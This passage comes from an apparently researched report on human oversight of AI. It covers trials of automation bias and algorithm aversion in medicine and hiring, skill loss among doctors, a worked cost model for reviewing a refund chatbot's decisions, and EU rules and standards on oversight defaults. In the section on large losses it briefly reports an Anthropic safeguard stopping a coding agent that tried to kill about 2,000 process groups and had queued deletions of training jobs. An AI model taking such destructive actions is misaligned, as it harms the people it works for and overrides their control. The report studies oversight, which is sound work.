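Training did not stop AI errors from impairing physicians' reasoning in the one randomised trial that Sánchez found. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unmodified suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without preventing it.

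Showing sources is another popular remedy, but it can backfire. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and shows the passages it relied on. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answers, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones.

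The cases that matter most for oversight are the 48 in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them (65%). They kept it in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought none of the sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought at least one did.

These groups are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad sources at random. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more inclined to see support in a source, and would probably have given way anyway. But the difference is large, and it is plausible that an overseer who is told to check the source would find a passage that seems relevant and stop thinking. Explanations can fail in a similar way. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations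 of the AI's reasoning did not cancel the effect.

A more encouraging result comes from a randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with an AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, but only 12 of those errors (10%) were recorded as causing harm because a pathologist adopted the wrong answer. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108, because the count excludes cases where the pathologist would have been wrong even without the AI.

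*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether doctors in real consultations copied a chatbot's assessments of their patients into their notes. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had received an assessment from the notes of doctors who had not. Doctors who received one do not seem to have pasted in the chatbot's conclusions, but this analysis did not test whether they noticed its mistakes.

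### Professionals who ignored good advice

Overseers can also fail by rejecting output they should have accepted. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a large experiment by the European Commission's JRC that found this failure and a second one.

The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to do sums for five minutes and to decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to build two AI advisers. The "generic" one took gender and nationality into account, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" one ignored both. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done. About a third had no AI, a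 third had the fair adviser and a third had the generic one, and participants were told which kind they had.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, but they barely followed either. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The result is less damning because they relied on the advice so little that there was not much room to follow one AI more than the other.

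The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), shows how much this reluctance worsened outcomes. The banking figures are the average amount repaid on a loan of 100 points, and the human resources figures are the average number of correct sums.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking: applicants the professionals chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
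| Banking: applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Human resources: applicants the professionals chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Human resources: applicants the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Working alone, the professionals did no better than chance, and having an AI did not improve their results. The AI did better by itself, but its lead is probably somewhat exaggerated because the researchers did not test it on a separate set of applicants.

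The AI's bias still affected the professionals' choices. Without AI, they were 4.2 percentage points more likely to choose a woman than an otherwise similar man, and 3.5 points less likely to choose an applicant from the other country than a compatriot. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. The discriminatory AI shifted choices towards men and Germans. The conference paper describes this result as discrimination against women overall, but the full report finds that the preference for women clearly reversed only among male participants. German professionals still preferred Germans with either AI.

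Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a computer's advice, rather than automation bias. That seems fair for this task, but the task was strange. Few recruiters have ever had to predict how well someone does arithmetic from their age, income and nationality, and a professional might reasonably distrust a machine's predictions about it. Recruiters who face 400 CVs and a deadline may rely much more on an AI's ranking.

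Two of the study's smaller findings may carry over to real workplaces better than the 55% figure. Participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it, so an organisation cannot learn how its overseers behave by asking them. The 13 participants interviewed tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

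### Whether the person improves on the AI

People working with an AI often do worse than the AI would alone, both because they follow wrong advice and because they ignore good advice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that the combination did better on average than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks. The combination improved on the better of the two when that was the person, and did worse when it was the AI.

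Later trials with language models have mostly repeated the pattern. In one that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with ordinary reference material, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that the physicians had written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but tested neither explanation. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, physicians did better with AI than with ordinary resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs, but they did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

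In the skin disease study, better oversight could have made the physicians more accurate than CORA alone. The counts that Chanda and colleagues published imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, while the physicians reached 82.6% with its help. They would have reached 94% if they had accepted every correct answer from CORA and kept their own answer whenever they were right and CORA was wrong.

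Whether this counts as a failure depends on the alternative. If the law or common sense rules out letting the AI decide alone, the relevant comparison is with unaided people, and 37 of the 46 physicians did better with the AI than without it.

The strongest evidence for combining people and AI comes from breast screening. MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, compared AI-supported reading by radiologists with the standard practice of having two radiologists read each image. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload was 44% lower. The number of cancers that appeared between screenings did not rise, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, AI prompts raised the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) from 40.4%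 to 54.8%. Both trials show that AI can improve doctors' results, but neither tested the AI alone, so they don't show how much the doctors contributed.

Sánchez suggests that these trials went better than the ones with language models because a screening tool's output is easier to check. The tool marks a spot, which the doctor can look at and judge, while a language model produces a finished diagnosis in confident prose that takes nearly as much work to check as diagnosing the patient from scratch. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis that no trial has tested directly. It would also explain why Claude Code users question a short plan much more often than a command, since a plan is easier to compare with what they wanted.

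People also add value when they have information that the system lacks. Users most often interrupted Claude Code to give it missing context or a correction, and improving the model would not supply facts such as a finance team's plan to move to a new database next week. The JRC's participants believed they had this kind of advantage, and said they could judge individual cases and "soft" qualities better than an AI. The experiment gave them no chance to show it, because they saw the same six facts about each applicant that the AI's designers had to work with.

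### Designs that made people more critical

If the effort of checking is the main obstacle, changing the design should help, and some experiments have found that it does. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing" designs with 199 participants. These designs made people think before they could use an AI's advice, for instance by asking for their own answer first or by making them wait for the AI's. People using these designs accepted wrong advice less often than those who just saw the advice with an explanation. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, which is a problem for a company that lets its staff choose their own tools.

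Asking overseers to answer before they see the AI's answer is not enough to ensure that they catch its errors. All the physicians in the skin disease study answered before they saw CORA's answer, but still abandoned a correct answer in about a third of the cases where CORA was wrong. Answering first gives overseers something to compare with the AI's answer, but it does not help them decide which is right.

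Explanations can help people catch AI errors if they make checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with an AI's assistance. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much quicker to verify. They had little effect when checking with the explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze. Anyone can see whether a path in a maze is blocked. CORA's sources also appeared to make checking easier, but a passage about the right disease can seem to support the wrong answer.

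Designers can also reduce the number of things a person has to check. The testers' drop from 17% to 5% suggests that 50 prompts use up most of an overseer's attention, so removing the harmless ones should leave more for the rest. Nobody has yet shown this with planted errors, and if nearly all the remaining prompts are harmless too, users may go back to clicking through them without checking.

### Loss of skill

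Overseers who lose practice at a task, as Bainbridge warned, may also become worse at catching the AI's errors. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres provided the first direct clinical evidence of such a loss of skill. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

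The drop is large enough to matter to patients, but the researchers could not isolate its cause because they used existing records and did not assign anyone at random. The patients examined without AI after it was introduced may have differed from the earlier ones. Doctors may also have made less effort on days without it, which would be a change of habit rather than a loss of skill.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such drop in a comparison they had planned in advance. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total before they had the AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

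| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped only the inexperienced doctors. Their rate after the AI was removed looked higher than before, but the difference almost vanished once the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each examination. The doctors had therefore neither lost skill nor learnt anything lasting from the AI.

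The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In the Norwegian study, experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after exposure to the AI were 0.93 times their odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's corresponding estimate for adenomas is 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The intervals overlap, and both results are compatible with a modest loss of skill. The Norwegian study also did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, which AI prompts help doctors find, so it would have missed a decline limited to them. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and two years of ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

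Beginners may even benefit from training with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so a couple of talented trainees could have produced the difference.

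Colonoscopy is a physical skill, and these doctors kept practising it while using the AI. A recruiter who stops reading CVs or a programmer who stops writing code loses much more practice, so the Norwegian result is less reassuring for them. Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly test how well their doctors perform without the AI. An employer could do the same by giving recruiters a batch of old applications once or twice a year, with the AI's scores hidden, and comparing the results with those from before they had the tool.

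## When a human check is worth its cost

Whether a human reviewer saves more money than they cost depends on how often the system errs, what share of the errors the reviewer catches, what an error costs and what the reviewer's time costs. A reviewer can therefore catch most errors and still cost more than they save, or catch few and be worth paying because each catch saves enough money.

Suppose a company has someone review n of an AI system's decisions. Without the reviews, it loses n × p × L, where p is the share of decisions that are wrong and L is the loss from each. With the reviews, it still suffers the errors that the person misses, and it also pays for the person's time and for the correct decisions they overturn. The difference between the two is the net benefit of reviewing:

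n × [p × d × L − c − (1 − p) × f × M]

The right-hand column gives invented figures for an online shop's refund chatbot.

| Term | Meaning | Refund chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| n | Decisions reviewed per month | 10,000 |
| p | Error rate | 2% |
| d | Detection rate | 60% or 13.6% |
| L | Loss from each error that nobody catches | €200 |
| c | Cost of one review | €1.50 |
| f | Share of correct decisions that the reviewer overrides | 1% |
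| M | Loss from each false override | €20 |

A review costs €1.50 if it takes three minutes of a clerk who costs €30 an hour.

Tests of this kind are well established. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* uses misses, false alarms, their costs and the prior probability of failure to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for faults. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives a loss-based rule for sending uncertain readings of invoices and bank statements to a reviewer.

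### Reviewing every refund

If reviewers catch 60% of errors, the average review saves €2.40 in errors, costs €1.50 in time and loses about €0.20 through false overrides, so the shop gains €7,040 a month. If they catch 13.6%, the rate for Anthropic's testers, the average review saves €0.54 and the shop loses €11,520 a month. The shop breaks even at a detection rate of 42.4%.

Even the good clerk raises accuracy only from 98% to 98.2%, because they catch 120 errors but overturn 98 correct decisions. Reviewing still pays because a missed error costs ten times as much as a false override. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that handing cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often on those cases than the model is. That is hard when the chatbot is already right 98% of the time.

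The assumed false-override rate of 1% is also optimistic. Anna, the clerk who caught 70% of errors but overturned 10% of correct decisions, would lose this shop €6,600 a month despite her higher detection rate.

The same formula gives the error rate above which a review pays for itself:

p > (c + f × M) ÷ (d × L + f × M)

For a reviewer who makes no mistakes, this threshold reduces to c ÷ L, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses to decide whether to send an answer for review. The shop's threshold would then be 0.75%. It is 1.4% for the clerk who catches 60% of errors and 6.2% for the one who catches 13.6%. The chatbot's error rate is 2%, so the shop makes money by using the first clerk and loses money by using the second.

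If all refund decisions looked equally risky, the shop should review either all of them or none, because each review would have the same expected value. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* describes quality expert W. Edwards Deming's version of this rule for factory parts. But the shop can often tell in advance which refund decisions are more likely to be wrong.

### Reviewing only the riskiest refunds

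Suppose the shop ranks the month's decisions by risk, and the riskiest 1,000 contain 120 of the 200 errors. The error rate is then 12% among those 1,000, well above both clerks' thresholds, and 0.9% among the other 9,000, below both thresholds.

| Decisions reviewed | Errors among them | Result at d = 60% | Result at d = 13.6% | Break-even detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 200 | +€7,040 | −€11,520 | 42.4% |
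| Riskiest 1,000 | 120 | +€12,724 | +€1,588 | 7.0% |
| Other 9,000 | 80 | −€5,684 | −€13,108 | 95.5% |

Targeting nearly doubles the good clerk's gain and turns the poor clerk's loss into a small profit. But the shop should not be satisfied with the poor clerk, because about 184 of the 200 errors would still get through.

Targeting also makes careful reviews worth their cost. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes that checking costs more when it is meant to detect more errors. Suppose a clerk spends six minutes on each case, at a cost of €3, and catches 90% of errors. If the clerk reviews everything, the shop's gain falls from €7,040 to €4,040, because most of the extra time is spent on decisions that were right. If the clerk reviews only the riskiest 1,000 cases, the gain rises from €12,724 to €18,424.

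Decisions can be ranked for review by the size of the possible loss as well as the likelihood of an error. A €900 holiday refund with a 3% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of €27, while a €15 mug with a 20% chance has an expected loss of only €3. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) also consider whether the reviewer can fix the error. They compared two ways of choosing a fifth of 720 answers for review, one by risk alone and the other by risk, impact and ease of repair. Both left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, but the first selected about 43 errors that could be repaired from the available evidence, and the second about 102. The errors were artificial and a fixed rule decided which were repairable, so the benefit might be smaller with human reviewers.

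### How well systems can pick out their own errors

The assumption that a tenth of the decisions contains 60% of the errors is optimistic for many language models. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested three models on questions about company accounts. When a probe that reads the model's internal activations ranked Qwen3-8B's answers by risk, the riskiest fifth contained 45% of the errors. If the refund chatbot's errors were spread like this, reviewing the riskiest 2,000 decisions would gain the shop €7,418 at a detection rate of 60% and lose it €934 at 13.6%. The comparison is a little harsh, because Qwen3-8B got about 30% of the questions wrong, so even a perfect ranking could have put only two thirds of its errors in the riskiest fifth.

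In another financial test, *Pinocchio* (2026) found that 83% of the errors were in the lowest-scoring half of the answers. If the shop's errors were equally concentrated, it would gain €11,453 with the good clerk but lose €3,952 with the poor one. The paper also assumes that a junior analyst's review costs $20. At €20 a review, checking even the riskiest 1,000 refunds would lose money if the reviewer caught 60% of the errors.

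A language model's stated confidence may not help the shop much in ranking its answers. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a model that classified changes in cancer treatment rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 in 96% of cases. Models also repeat many of their errors when asked again. When Wang put each question to Qwen3-8B eight more times, 19% of its original answers were wrong yet matched all eight repeats. The probe detected such errors better than the model's visible signs of confidence did, but it needs access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents a chatbot won't normally have.

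A more elaborate risk score does not always save money either. Yu and colleagues used a conventional classifier to predict days when a river would be too warm for salmon. Their learned risk score ranked the errors slightly better than the classifier's own probabilities did, but a simple rule based on those probabilities cost less, at 0.416 per day against 0.567 (where 1 is the cost of one review). The simple rule sent 31% of days to a person, and the learned score sent 44%. A company whose system produces reliable probabilities should probably try a simple rule based on them first.

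Breast screening provides the best evidence that selective review can work in practice. In a retrospective study of 99,489 Norwegian screenings, *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, the 29% with the highest AI scores included 97% of the cancers that screening had found. This shows how strongly risk can concentrate, although the risk measured was cancer rather than AI error. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI scores to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each image, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% went to a single reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% with standard double reading. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the improvement cannot be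 attributed to targeting alone. Every image still had at least one human reader, so the trial provides little evidence about leaving 9,000 cases unread.

### When the numbers change

A better chatbot can make blanket review a waste of money. If its error rate falls from 2% to 1% and nothing else changes, the good clerk's monthly gain of €7,040 becomes a loss of €4,980. The clerk's detection rate may fall too. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* reports an experiment in which people checked a model's marks on images and accepted more of its false alarms as it became more accurate. If the clerk's detection rate also fell to 50%, the loss would grow to €6,980.

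Tiredness has a similar effect. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) accounts for it when deciding which cases to send to a person, though it tested the method on simulated reviewers. The shop should measure its clerks' detection rate at their actual workload, because a rate from a short trial with fresh staff could make the reviews look profitable when they are not.

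Other safeguards also change the calculation, because p should count only the errors that reach the reviewer. If an automatic check first removed 89% of the chatbot's errors, 22 a month would remain. Even a perfect reviewer could then save only €4,400 a month, while the review would cost €15,000 in working time.

### Delay and learning

The formula leaves out the cost of waiting. If waiting for a clerk costs the shop more than about 70 cents per refund in complaints and lost business, reviewing every refund no longer pays, even at a detection rate of 60%. Reviewing the riskiest 1,000 would still pay until waiting cost €12.72 per case. The cost of waiting also varies. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models it as depending on the queue, since a case sent to a busy reviewer also delays the cases behind it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that as repeat reviewers of code written by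 AI agents gained experience, the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, possibly because of growing backlogs. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% over the same period, so the longer wait did not bring more objections.

The formula also omits the value of what reviewers learn. Suppose a clerk notices that the chatbot misreads the returns policy for sale items, which causes 40 of the 200 monthly errors. Correcting the fault saves €8,000 a month, far more than catching a few of those errors. This is a good reason to review some low-risk cases even when the errors caught would not cover the cost of checking.

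Checking a random sample is also the only way to find out whether the ranking works. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts reviewed the 40 items about which a model was least confident and 24 random others. They agreed with the model on 87% of the low-confidence items and all of the random ones. This is encouraging, but 24 items are too few to be strong evidence. A random sample of 24 from the shop's 9,000 low-risk refunds would contain no errors about 81% of the time, even though those refunds include 80 errors. A sample of 500, which costs €750 to review, would miss all of them only about 1% of the time.

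### Losses too large to average

Multiplying the probability of an error by the resulting loss works for refunds because they are numerous and individually small, but it works badly for a coding agent that could wipe a company's customer database. Anthropic describes auto mode stopping an agent that tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips.

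Nobody can estimate the probability of such an event precisely. If an agent has taken 10,000 actions without wiping a database, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence). For a loss of €1 million, the expected loss per action is therefore between €0 and €300, a range too wide to show whether a €1.50 review is worthwhile. Lonkar proposes separate limits for critical errors, which a system must meet regardless of its average performance. A company can apply the same principle by requiring approval for every action that could bankrupt it, even if the reviews don't pay for themselves on average, because it could not make up such a loss later.

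### Losses that fall on other people

The €200 in the refund example is the shop's own loss. If the chatbot wrongly refuses to refund a cancelled holiday, the customer may lose much more. Suppose each error also costs the customer €500 on average, which raises L from €200 to €700, and nothing else changes. At a detection rate of 13.6%, reviewing every decision then yields a net benefit of €2,080 instead of a loss of €11,520.

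The gap also affects a shop with a good clerk. Reviewing the 9,000 less risky decisions would cost the shop €5,684 a month more than it saves, so it has a financial reason to stop at 1,000. With customers' losses included, the same reviews produce a net benefit of €18,316, but the shop would pay for them while other people got most of the benefit.

Counting everyone's losses can weaken the case for review. When the chatbot pays a refund it should have refused, the customer gains what the shop loses, so the combined loss may be smaller than the shop's own. The shop should therefore estimate L separately for wrong payments and wrong refusals.

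Some economists expect the gap between what checking AI is worth to a firm and what it is worth to society to widen as AI spreads. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that AI is cutting the cost of work much faster than people can expand their capacity to check it, so firms can profit from deploying unverified systems while others bear part of the risk. In Pinter's model, from *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), AI agents that divert computing power from their assigned work raise the risk of an economy-wide loss, and each firm ignores its own contribution to that risk. But more spending on verification does not necessarily make people better off in the model. When every firm checks more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly restores the agents' incentive to divert computing power. Both papers are theoretical,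 and neither estimates the loss that a shop's customers bear.

### A right to a human decision

If Article 22 of the GDPR entitles a customer to have a person reconsider the refusal of a €3,000 refund, the shop must provide that review even if its clerks change too few decisions to cover their wages. The shop can still consider cost when organising the reviews, for instance by training two clerks to handle all such requests. Where the law requires human intervention only when the customer asks for it, the shop does not have to review decisions that customers have not asked it to reconsider.

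## What it means for oversight to be a default

A default is what applies unless someone with the authority to do so chooses otherwise, so the word covers anything from a ticked box in a settings menu to an assumption that a court makes until someone disproves it. An online shop that decides to have a clerk check its riskiest refunds must also decide how firm the rule is. The check is a default whether any clerk can skip it on a busy afternoon or only the finance director can suspend it, but it will catch much less in the first case.

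How firm a default is depends on who may depart from it, how difficult that is, and who has to justify their choice. When a company makes oversight the default, an employee has to justify leaving out a human check, whereas without the default, an employee who wants the check has to argue for it, perhaps against colleagues with a launch date to meet.

### Five kinds of default and a mandate

| Kind of rule | Who may depart from it | What departure costs | Who must give reasons |
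|---|---|---|---|
| Factory setting of a product | The user or the customer's administrator | A few clicks | Nobody |
| Internal rule with recorded exceptions | A manager with authority to grant exceptions | Time and paperwork | Whoever wants the exception |
| Voluntary code | Any organisation, by not joining or by leaving | Reputation, plus any penalty in the code | A signatory that breaks its promise, if the code says so |
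| Technical standard or professional norm | The organisation or the professional | Possibly a certificate, a contract or professional standing | The organisation, to its auditor or customers |
| Legal presumption that can be rebutted | A party with evidence against it | Gathering the evidence, and the risk of losing | That party |
| Mandate | Nobody in the organisation | Legal penalties | Reasons do not remove the duty |

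The shop's software might arrive with a setting that sends refunds above €200 to a clerk. Anyone with access to the menu can turn this off without telling anyone. If the shop adopts the same threshold as an internal rule, perhaps only the finance director can waive it, and the director has to record the reason and the dates. The record also shows whether staff still follow the rule as written. They often don't if the shop has granted exceptions for 300 of its last 1,000 large refunds.

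A legal presumption is an assumption that a court or authority makes until someone shows otherwise. The AI Act's exemption for Annex III systems works much like one, because the provider must give reasons for leaving the high-risk category and an authority can reject them.

A mandate is a legal duty that the organisation cannot opt out of. Once Article 14 applies, the provider of a CV-ranking tool must comply even if it can prove that recruiters catch few errors or that the checks cost more than they save. The provider does have some freedom over how to comply.

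How binding a rule is doesn't determine how much oversight it requires. A shop's internal default could require a clerk to approve every refund, which is stricter than anything Article 14 generally requires of a high-risk system. The shop could drop that default, but it could not drop a legal mandate, even one that required much less oversight.

### Codes of conduct under Article 95

The EU AI Act's *Article 95* requires the European Commission's AI Office and the member states to encourage and facilitate codes of conduct for systems outside the high-risk list. Under these codes, companies would voluntarily apply some or all of the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, to those systems. Because the duty falls on public authorities, a company that ignores every code does not breach Article 95.

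Providers and deployers can write a code individually or through a trade association, and can involve charities, universities and other interested groups. One code can cover several systems with similar purposes, so online retailers could write one for refund chatbots, with a working stop function, a weekly sample of decisions and a human review whenever a customer disputes a refusal. Authorities have to consider the needs of small and medium-sized companies when they encourage such codes, and the 2026 amendments extended this to somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps.

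The article's first paragraph refers to the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's third chapter, which concern the system's design. The deployer's duty to assign competent, well-supported people to oversee the system is in Section 3. If the retailers copied only Section 2, they would promise a chatbot that people can oversee, but not that anyone will oversee it. They are free to add the Section 3 duty.

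Article 95 also provides for codes with broader aims, such as applying the EU's ethical guidelines for trustworthy AI, which include human agency and oversight. This part expressly covers deployers and calls for clear objectives and performance indicators. The paragraph on the high-risk requirements mentions no indicators, but a code without any would be hard to distinguish from a statement of good intentions. For an oversight code, an obvious indicator would be the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

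No code under Article 95 appears to have been published by early December 2026. A Portuguese government page, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, gives publication dates for codes of practice on general-purpose AI models (10 July 2025) and on marking AI-generated content (10 June 2026), but for Article 95 it describes only the codes' purpose. A company may have adopted one with little publicity, since the article does not create a public register.

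This may be partly because the two published codes help companies comply with duties they already have. If a developer of general-purpose models does not follow the approved code, it must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its obligations. A retailer with a refund chatbot has no Article 14 duty, so an Article 95 code would give it no comparable legal advantage.

The closest existing scheme is the AI Pact, through which the European Commission helps companies prepare for the Act. More than 230 companies have signed its pledges, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and SAP. The core pledges are to adopt a strategy for governing AI, identify systems likely to be high-risk, and promote AI literacy among staff. Over half have made further pledges, including on human oversight.

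None of these pledges is legally binding, and companies can sign them only until the Act fully applies. They also serve a different purpose from an Article 95 code. A retailer that promises to oversee its CV-screening tool before the deadline has agreed to meet a future duty early, but that promise doesn't cover its refund chatbot.

After a year of the Pact, the European Commission reported that all signatories had started work on the core commitments. It had received 105 reports from them, fewer than half the number of current signatories even if each report came from a different company, although some may have joined too recently to report. The claim about all signatories must therefore rest partly on something other than the reports. A company's own report is also weak evidence that its overseers catch errors.

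### Standards that are hard to avoid

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. According to SureCloud, a compliance software company, the standard's Annex A contains 38 controls in nine areas. Each organisation determines which of these controls apply to its own risks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association.

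An organisation must list every control in a Statement of Applicability and justify including or excluding each one. The Cloud Security Alliance describes this document as the auditor's main starting point. SureCloud warns that an exclusion without a credible rationale becomes an audit finding. It adds that a team that uses AI only to search internal documents may reasonably exclude a control that is critical for a lender. SAP publishes its statement, so customers as well as auditors can examine it.

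This is a strong form of default, because departure is allowed but someone outside the organisation looks at the reasons. What the standard makes the default is less clear-cut, at least for human oversight. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has matched the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 to its own voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Three of the outcomes in the NIST framework concern oversight directly:

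- Policies and procedures define who is responsible for overseeing AI systems and how people and AI divide the work (Govern 3.2).
- The organisation documents the limits of the system's knowledge and how people may use and oversee its output (Map 2.2).
- The organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight (Map 3.5).

NIST matches these to ISO controls with broader titles, such as "Human resources" and "Objectives for responsible use of AI system". ISMS.online, another compliance vendor, says such objectives can lead to strategies that include mechanisms for human oversight.

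The NIST outcomes do not prescribe an oversight pattern. The shop could meet the last one by stating that a supervisor reads 50 refund decisions every Friday, testing whether the supervisor catches planted errors, and keeping the results. It could also meet that outcome with a clerk who approves every refund. A company that had only written a name on an organisational chart would not meet it, because it would have defined its oversight without assessing it.

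Certification gives outsiders limited information about any one system. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not amount to compliance with the AI Act, because the standard covers a management system and is not a technical specification for individual AI systems. A certified company could have an excellent procedure for deciding how to oversee its AI and still leave oversight of its refund chatbot to one overworked clerk.

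Customers can nevertheless make the standard very hard to avoid. Suppose a bank buys customer service software only from certified suppliers. A small chatbot company is legally free to ignore the standard, but if 60% of its sales go to banks with the same policy, it would lose those sales by doing so. A certified company would still have some choice about oversight, provided it could justify that choice in its Statement of Applicability.

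A contract could remove that choice by specifying the check, for instance by requiring a person to approve every refund above €200. If the supplier switched the check off, the bank could cancel the contract or claim damages. For the supplier, this might feel much like a mandate, but the bank and the supplier can agree to drop the clause, which they can't do with Article 14.

Auditors don't usually enforce professional norms. AWS, for example, lists human oversight among its best practices for AI systems and rates the risk of omitting it as "High", but an engineer can ignore this advice without anyone's permission. The engineer may have to justify that choice only after an accident, when a manager or a court asks why the system lacked a safeguard that a major supplier recommends.

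### The presumption of automation

In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using an algorithm called HART to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers formally made every final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS, they frequently followed the algorithm's recommendation.

The EDPS argues that before the officer sees anything, a system like this has already evaluated which data are relevant, drawn inferences from them and arrived at a suggestion. If the officer then accepts the suggestion mainly because a computer produced it, the process is in effect automated. The EDPS therefore proposes a "presumption of automation by default" where operators rely heavily on recommendations. The deployer should treat the system as if it operated autonomously and apply effective human oversight, for example through an interface that prompts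 the operator to think critically.

The proposal is not law. The EDPS says its paper offers no legal interpretation and is not meant to classify every recommendation system as an automated decision-maker. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to credit scores in SCHUFA but did not create a general presumption.

A legal version of the default would mainly shift the burden of proof. Someone who thinks an official merely copied a score may struggle to prove it, because the authority holds the records and knows how its staff work. Under a presumption, the authority would have to show that the official made a real decision.

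Lawmakers would have to decide how much reliance triggers the presumption and what evidence rebuts it. A low override rate should not settle the question, because it is weak evidence here for the same reasons as elsewhere. An authority would have a better case if its officials had done well at catching errors planted in a test.

Heavy reliance on a system is sensible when it is more accurate than its operators. Under the presumption, operators could still follow good recommendations, but the deployer could not count the operators as a safeguard without evidence that they work as one.

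### The change of default in Claude Code

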